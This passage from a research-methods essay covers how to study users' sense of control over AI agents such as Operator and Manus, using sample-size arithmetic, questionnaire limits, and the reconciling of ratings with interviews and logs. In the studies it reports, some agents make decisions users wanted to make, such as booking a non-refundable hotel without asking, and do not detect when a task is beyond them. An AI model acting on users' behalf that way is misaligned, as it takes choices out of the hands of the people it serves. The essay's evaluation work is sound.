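These figures assume that everyone who experiences the failure notices and reports it, which is a poor assumption for over-reliance. If only half of those affected mention it, the chance of hearing about a failure that affects 10 percent of users falls to 0.46 with 12 interviews and 0.80 with 31. The upper limit after 12 interviews in which no one mentions the failure doubles to about 44 percent.

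Common practice is no better guide to sample size. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, reviewed all 465 papers from CHI 2014, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Of these, 423 included a study with participants. Sample sizes ranged from 1 to 916,000, and the most common was 12. Caine warns that a number isn't right just because many others have used it. She also argues that there is no threshold at which a sample becomes big enough, because each additional participant adds something, though less and less.

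Shome and colleagues justify their 31 participants by citing Caine's figure of 12 and earlier findings that saturation often comes within 12 to 24 interviews. Their sample is larger than either figure, but it was spread over two agents and three tasks, and only ten people made slides with Operator. If a problem occurred only in that combination and affected 10 percent of users, it had a 0.65 chance of appearing at least once. Researchers should therefore do this calculation for the smallest group they want to draw conclusions about.

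### When "8 of 12 said" is fair

Braun and Clarke criticize reporting how often a theme occurs, and their criticism is fair for open-ended interviews. A participant who never mentioned the agent's questions may have had no complaint, or the interviewer may have spent the time on something else. A count such as "eight of 12 mentioned it" therefore partly reflects which topics came up in the interviews.

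The count is fair if all 12 people had the same chance to be counted. The interviewer must have asked everyone the question in the same words, and the coders must have applied one definition to every answer. They should count people rather than passages, or six complaints from one talkative participant will look like a widespread problem. Shome and colleagues' count of participants who ran into an operational error is fair because they had a recording of every session and didn't rely on participants to mention the error. For most complaints they report "several" or "many" participants, which is vaguer but implies nothing about the people who didn't bring them up. Tang and colleagues report that "some participants" felt "carried along", which could mean two people or twelve.

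A good sentence reports the count, the number of participants and how many raised the point unprompted, as in "Eight of the 12 participants named a choice they would have wanted to make, five of them before we asked." Writing "67 percent of users" would suggest that the result holds for users in general. Even if the 12 had been a random sample of all users, the true share could be anywhere between about 35 and 90 percent, and people who volunteer for a study of AI agents are not a random sample.

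Some questions can be answered with small counts. If even one participant paid for a room without knowing it was non-refundable, the booking screen allows that mistake. A designer can fix the screen without knowing whether the problem affects 3 percent of users or 30.

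## Comparing interviews with scales and logs

Interviews, ratings and logs of the same session don't always match. A participant may rate an agent 6 out of 7 and then complain at length in the interview that it took over. The researcher should check whether the rating and the complaint are about the same thing before deciding which to believe.

### What the common scales ask

Most scales that people fill in after a session have no item on control. On the System Usability Scale (SUS), for example, people rate ten statements, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex", from 1 to 5, and researchers convert the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The statement closest to control is "I felt very confident using the system", but a user can feel confident while the agent makes all the decisions.

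NASA-TLX, a workload scale, covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The Rating Scale Mental Effort is a single line on which people mark how much effort a task took. The Creativity Support Index covers what a tool offers for creative work, such as room to explore ideas. Trust scales mostly concern whether a system is reliable and whether people would depend on it. They can miss lost control, because a traveller may trust an agent completely and still have wanted to choose the hotel.

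Psychologists have scales for the sense of agency, but these fit agent sessions poorly. In *The Sense of Agency Scale*, Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017) set out to measure people's general beliefs about their own agency. Their scale could provide a baseline, since a person who feels little control over anything may also report little control over an agent, but it can't show what happened in a particular session.

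The similarly named Sense of Agency Rating Scale does concern one specific experience. Its developers made it for hypnosis research, and *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues*, a virtual reality study, used a general version. One item is "My experiences and actions were under my control." But when someone works with an AI agent, most of the actions are the agent's, so a user who only typed a request and watched could truthfully agree. On this scale, effortlessness also counts as a sign of altered agency, but people use AI agents to save effort.

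| Scale | What people rate | Item on control of the session |
|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale | Ease of use, complexity, consistency, confidence | No |
| NASA-TLX | Six kinds of workload | No |
| Rating Scale Mental Effort | Effort | No |
| Creativity Support Index | Support for creative work | No |
| Trust scales | Reliability, willingness to depend on the system | Usually not |
| Sense of Agency Scale | General beliefs about one's own agency | No, control in general |
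| Sense of Agency Rating Scale | Agency in one experience | Yes, but over the person's own actions |

Researchers who want a rating of felt control usually write their own item. *The development of a sense of control scale* notes that earlier studies measured felt control in very different ways. A 5 in one study may not mean the same as a 5 in another, so a report should print the exact wording of its item.

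### Measuring agency without asking about it

Some psychologists measure agency indirectly, through how people perceive time. In a typical experiment, the participant watches a fast-moving clock hand and presses a key whenever they like. A tone follows a fraction of a second later. The participant then reports where the hand was at the key press or at the tone. People tend to place their own key press slightly too late and the tone slightly too early, so the two seem closer together than they were. This effect, called intentional binding, is weaker or even reversed when something else makes the finger move, so researchers have used its size as a measure of agency. Participants can't easily adjust this measure to please anyone.

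Psychologists dispute whether binding measures agency. Critics argue that binding comes from believing that one event caused another, since the interval between a key press and its effect can also seem shorter when a machine presses the key. If they are right, binding could show that a user believed their click had caused a booking, but not that they felt they had a say in it.

Binding also doesn't clearly match what people report. *Measuring the Sense of Agency*, which adapts Tapal and colleagues' scale for French speakers, discusses the lack of clear correlations between direct measures of agency, such as ratings, and indirect ones. Tapal and colleagues suggested that researchers had lacked a good measure of people's general beliefs about agency. *Validation of the Italian Sense of Agency Scale* links ratings to a considered judgement of agency and indirect measures to a lower-level feeling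 that comes from movement.

An interviewer wants the user's judgement about who directed the session, such as "It should have asked me about the hotel." Binding experiments study the feeling of control over a simple action, such as a finger movement. They also use short intervals, usually well under a few seconds, whereas an agent may work for ten minutes after one click. The method might help to test whether a stop button feels responsive, but it can't replace a question about who directed a session.

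### Better scores and a feeling of being carried along

In the Human Tool study, the agent-led version scored better than the ordinary one on many scales, but some users felt led. Its trip plans were more accurate (86.72 percent against 72.66), and writers reported less mental effort with it (a mean of 70.6 against 87.9). Its mean usability score was 70.9 against 58.2 for trips and 79.8 against 60.2 for stories. On the Creativity Support Index, which only the writers completed, it scored 75.5 against 52.8.

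None of these measures has an item that would reveal the feeling of being "carried along", which participants described in their own words. None of the 23 items in Tang and colleagues' own scale measures how much control the user felt. The closest items cover whether the AI seeks permission, requests approval and is clear about when the user must take responsibility. An agent could do all three and still choose which decisions the user gets to make.

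The problem may even raise scores on the scale. One item reads "The AI's guidance is easy for me to understand and follow", and participants rated the agent-led version higher on guidance in both tasks. Somebody who felt carried along could have given the guidance a 7, because strong guidance is easy to follow. One traveller, TP-8, was pleased that "it walked me through in order", and the complaint about being carried along may well be about the same behaviour.

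The interviews and the ratings gave consistent results on effort. TP-11 described the "management burden" of working with the ordinary version, and others mentioned having to rewrite prompts and check the results. These comments show where the effort went, which the ratings can't, but the ratings measure the size of the difference for writers. The ratings for trips also favoured the agent-led version, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = .080).

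That trip-planning figure is unusual, because Tang and colleagues state that they report only significant results. This selective reporting makes the agent-led version look more consistently better than it may have been. If they tested all 23 items separately in both tasks, about two of the 46 comparisons would come out significant by chance even if the systems were identical. Chance is unlikely to explain the largest differences, several of which have p-values below .001. But a reader interested in control also needs to know where the agent-led version made no difference, and the paper mostly leaves that out.

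### High usability scores beside five barriers

Usability scores for Operator and Manus were mostly high, although the same study found five serious barriers to using them. These are the mean SUS scores, each from 9 to 13 people:

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday planning | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Slide making | 69.8 | 90.6 |

According to Shome and colleagues, the agents didn't behave as users expected, acted without first earning users' trust, didn't adapt to different ways of working together, produced too much for users to read, and didn't detect when a task was beyond them. They concluded that the scores and these findings are both genuine, because users got real value from the agents but also met frictions that would add up with longer use or higher stakes.

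The interviews support this reading, because the same people praised the agent and wanted a way to stop or pause it. P23 wanted a stop button but called the agent "worth it in every sense of the word". P26 wanted a pause button and didn't fully trust the agent to plan a trip, yet praised its work as "very comprehensive and thorough". Both could give a high SUS score without contradicting themselves, since no SUS statement is about stopping or pausing.

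The scale scores reflected some of the trouble. Operator's lowest mean, 69.8, was for slides, the task in which presentation websites often blocked it. These scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20.9 points, compared with 8.6 for Operator on holidays. Some people may not have met the problem, or may not have noticed it, but the mean alone isn't enough to tell which.

Novelty may also explain the high scores, as Shome and colleagues acknowledge. Novices may rate the agent a few points higher because they are impressed to see software open websites by itself. A second session some weeks later would help to test this.

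The researchers could also use the existing data to compare the SUS scores of people who complained about control with the scores of those who did the same task with the same agent and didn't complain. If the scores were similar, the SUS didn't reflect the problem. If the complainers scored ten points lower, the SUS did reflect it, but the mean score didn't show it. With about ten people in each group, only a large difference would be convincing.

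### Satisfied users who feel less in control

Researchers can compare satisfaction and control directly by asking about both. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. On five-point scales, satisfaction averaged 4.22 and perceived control 3.33. The standardised difference was *d* = 0.72, calculated here as the average gap between each person's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about three in four people would have rated their satisfaction higher than their control.

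The size of the gap deserves some caution because the two ratings come from different questions. The satisfaction rating combined an item on how well the chatbot helped with tasks and one on enjoyment, while the control rating came from a single item whose wording Pyae doesn't print. People may find it easier to agree that a chatbot is helpful than that they are in charge of it, so a 4 for satisfaction may not mean the same as a 4 for control.

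The correlation between the two is better evidence that they are separate. It was .32, which means that satisfaction accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in control (0.32² = 0.10). Single items are noisy, and noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. Suppose the control item had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 would mean no noise. The satisfaction score had a reliability of about 0.9, so the corrected correlation would be

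0.32 / √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.44.

That is still far from 1. A researcher who measures only satisfaction will therefore learn rather little about control.

Pyae also compared people's ratings of two statements, "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". The correlation was .01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.15 to .17. One respondent wrote that they usually trust the chatbot's responses but always check them. This suggests that researchers can't use a trust rating to estimate how much people check.

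This result is tentative. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to all ten rating items, the correlation changed to −.12 but was still not significant. Participants also reported their own checking, and people who do check may check the wrong thing, as some did in the experiment with silent defects.

The respondents were a convenience sample from technology-oriented online communities, and about 70 percent were students. They also described their use of chatbots in general, so the figures may not apply to people who have just finished a session with an agent. An agent acts between messages, which could widen the gap between satisfaction and control.

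### Ratings that did detect a loss of control

Scales can reveal lost control if they include an item about it. Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025) tested ResQ, a tool built on GPT-4o, in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*. ResQ reads an incoming email, turns its requests into multiple-choice questions and drafts a reply from the user's answers. The user can edit the draft before sending it, so ResQ is a writing tool rather than an agent.

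In a study by Miura and colleagues, twelve people in Japan answered six emails with ResQ, six with an AI tool that needed a written prompt, and six without AI. After each set they rated, among other things, how much they felt that they had written the replies and how much they felt in control of the content. ResQ scored significantly lower than both alternatives on both questions. But people had a lower workload, were more satisfied and wrote faster with ResQ. Without the two questions about agency and control, ResQ would have looked better in almost every way.

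The study's ratings worked well for three reasons. Earlier studies had led the researchers to expect a loss, so they wrote items that asked about it directly. Every participant used all three methods and could compare them. Participants' ratings also mostly moved in the same direction, so the averages hid little disagreement. Kendall's W, a statistic that is 1 when everyone ranks the options identically, was 0.95 for agency and 0.89 for control.

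Interviews in a second study gave a weaker result. People used ResQ for their own email over five days and then gave a one-hour interview. Only three of the eight whose interviews the researchers analysed reported feeling less agency and control. One said their role had changed from author to editor, and another compared the process to an assembly line.

The other five reported no change, and their reasons help explain the difference between the studies. P7 said the emails' content was closely related to them and that they checked it carefully. P2 replaced words they wouldn't normally use. In the first study, people played invented roles and answered emails supplied by strangers, so they had less reason to make the replies their own. Participants in the second study could also choose when to use ResQ, and some avoided it for private messages.

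The two results are consistent with each other. Three out of eight is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 9 to 76 percent, and the studies had different participants and comparisons. Miura and colleagues' sample interview questions cover overall impressions, changes in habits, the emails, and relationships with the recipients, but not control. Interviews, like scales, can miss a loss of control when nobody asks about it.

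### When the log disagrees with the rating

People's ratings can also seem to conflict with the record of what they did. In *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 80 students worked in pairs to research topics such as air pollution. The pairs talked in Slack and used a different search tool for each of four tasks. One tool, CoSearchAgent, followed the conversation, asked clarifying questions, searched the web and wrote an answer with sources.

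Of the three tools built into the chat, participants rated CoSearchAgent highest for saving time, at 5.70 out of 7, although its lead was not statistically significant. But its sessions were the longest. Pairs exchanged messages for 20.5 minutes on average, compared with 16.1 minutes when they searched Google themselves. In the interviews, 23 participants called CoSearchAgent slow, and 13 found its clarifying questions burdensome.

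The rating was not necessarily wrong. Participants clicked 13 search results per task with CoSearchAgent, compared with 23 with a tool that only listed results, so they may have saved time on reading but lost it waiting. The rating item included no point of comparison for the agent, and nobody rated Google on it. The pairs also had about 20 minutes for each task, so some may have kept talking because there was time left.

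The log shows that the sessions were longer, but not whether anyone minded. The interviews show that some people did. A better rating item would specify what the agent is being compared with, for example "I would have finished sooner by searching Google myself."

Frustration ratings didn't differ significantly between the tools either, despite the complaints about clarifying questions. Someone annoyed by two questions in a 20-minute session may reasonably report little frustration overall.

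### Why the answers diverge

These cases suggest several explanations for a disagreement between a rating and an interview, and more than one may apply to the same person.

The simplest explanation for high scores alongside complaints in interviews is that the scale has no item on the problem. This fits both Human Tool and the SUS scores for Operator and Manus. If no item covers control, a high score is no reason to doubt a complaint about losing it.

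**An average can hide users who felt little control.** If six people rate their control at 6 and six rate it at 2, the mean is 4, the same as if all 12 had chosen 4. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, eight people tried a tool for making images, stories and videos and rated their ownership of the work on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no change. The mean was 3.22, which looks like almost no effect, but half of the participants felt strong ownership and others felt little or none. The researchers warn that combined agency scores can hide such splits.

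Averaging over items has a similar effect. In the SUS, one point on one statement changes the final score by 2.5 points. A user who marks one statement two points lower because there was no stop button lowers the score from 90 to 85, which still looks excellent.

**Novelty or politeness raises the score.** People may be impressed by their first agent or reluctant to criticise a researcher's system. This can affect interviews too, as happened in Bangalore with the interviewer's own video player. But people can start an interview politely and criticise later, while a rating combines both in one number.

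**The participant had different moments in mind.** People often fill in a scale with the finished result in front of them, so a good itinerary may largely determine the rating. If the interviewer plays the recording from minute nine, the participant thinks about the booking instead, and the two answers can differ yet both be accurate.

When one vivid event dominates an interview, the rating may be the better summary of the session. The traveller with the Lisbon booking accepted nine of the agent's 14 choices and objected to five. An interview would probably be mostly about the non-refundable room, because there is little to say about a convenient morning flight. Researchers can make this imbalance worse by quoting the angriest sentence.

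Researchers need to link each person's rating, log and transcript by participant number to distinguish these explanations, because group averages can show that the methods disagree but seldom show why.

### Which method can show which failure

The methods also differ in what they can detect. The rating items in the table are suggestions, and participants should always be able to answer "doesn't apply".

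| Failure | Interview | Scale | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Shows what the user wanted to change and whether they knew how | Works with a specific item: "I could change what the agent was doing when I wanted to" | Shows attempts to stop or correct the agent and whether they worked, but not wishes the user never acted on |
| Unwanted task allocation | Shows which steps the user wanted to do or decide | "The agent made decisions I wanted to make" gives a count of users, but not the steps | Shows who did each step, but not who should have |
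| One-way information flow | Shows what the user felt the agent ignored or didn't tell them | "The agent used what I told it" covers one direction only | Shows whether the agent used or answered a message |
| Missed request for input | Shows which choices the user wanted to be asked about, if they know the agent made them | "The agent should have asked me more often" misses choices the user never noticed | Shows every recorded choice the agent made alone, but not which ones mattered |
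| Over-reliance | Shows what the user thinks they checked and why they stopped | Weak, since people were often confident about work with a missed defect | Shows checks, and with a seeded fault, whether the user found the error |

The log is the best evidence of what happened, but its counts can be ambiguous. Shome and colleagues propose measuring how often users have to interrupt or correct an agent, how long they take to recover from an error, and how often the agent gets stuck without recognising it. Few interruptions could mean that the agent did well, that the user didn't know how to interrupt, or that the user had left the room. An interviewer can find out which by asking what the user was doing at the time.

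A log can correct a person's account only if it covers the same session. Professionals described their use of AI as more collaborative than usage data suggested, but that data did not cover the same sessions.

### What to do when they disagree

Suppose a participant rates the statement "I felt in control of planning this trip" at 6 out of 7, but later says in the interview, "It just booked the hotel. I'd have liked to choose that." The researcher can work through the disagreement between the rating and the comment in four steps.

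1. **Check the item.** If the participant had rated only satisfaction or ease of use, there would be nothing to reconcile. Here the item does concern control, but over the whole trip, while the complaint concerns one hotel.

2. **Check the log.** It may show that the agent booked the hotel without asking, which would confirm the event behind the complaint. If it shows that the agent offered three hotels and the participant clicked one, the complaint needs a different explanation. Perhaps the participant didn't realise that the click would complete the booking.

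3. **Read the score back.** The interviewer might say, "You gave this statement a 6, and you also told me you'd have liked to choose the hotel. What were you thinking of when you marked the 6?"

4. **Report both.** The researcher keeps the original score and the complaint, and adds the participant's explanation.

The Human Tool guide includes a step similar to the third step, in which the interviewer reads out the two scores and asks whether they match the participant's expectations. The idea is good, but the question is easy to answer with just a yes and doesn't refer to anything the participant said. Naming one item and one moment gives the participant something specific to explain.

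The participant's explanation can change what the designer should do. If they say "I could have stopped it at any point", they were rating their power to step in, and the agent may only need to ask about hotels. If they say "I was thinking of the flights", the score and the complaint concern different parts of the session. If they say "I didn't want to be too harsh", the interviewer has reason to distrust their other high ratings. If they say "The hotel wasn't a big deal, really", the interviewer may have made too much of the complaint.

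Reading a score back also puts pressure on people to sound consistent. They may invent a reason that makes both answers fit, much as the shoppers found reasons for choosing a pair of stockings. The interviewer can reduce the pressure by saying that people often have mixed views of a session, and by reading a score back to everyone, even those whose answers agree. If only people with conflicting answers hear their scores, the question suggests that they made a mistake. The interviewer should read scores back after asking the other questions about the session. If a participant wants to change a rating, the interviewer should record the new number next to the old one, but the analysis should use the old one.

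Ratings and interview findings belong side by side in the write-up. Here is an invented example: "Participants rated their control at 5.8 out of 7 on average. Seven of the 12 also named a choice they had wanted to make, and the logs show that the agent made that choice without asking in six of those seven sessions." It would be a mistake to lower the average because of the complaints or to dismiss the complaints because of the average.

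In another study, Tang and colleagues could turn the complaint into a rating item by asking everyone to rate "I felt carried along by the agent" after using each version. The interviews have already shown that the feeling exists, and the ratings would show how many people have it and whether the ordinary version causes it too.
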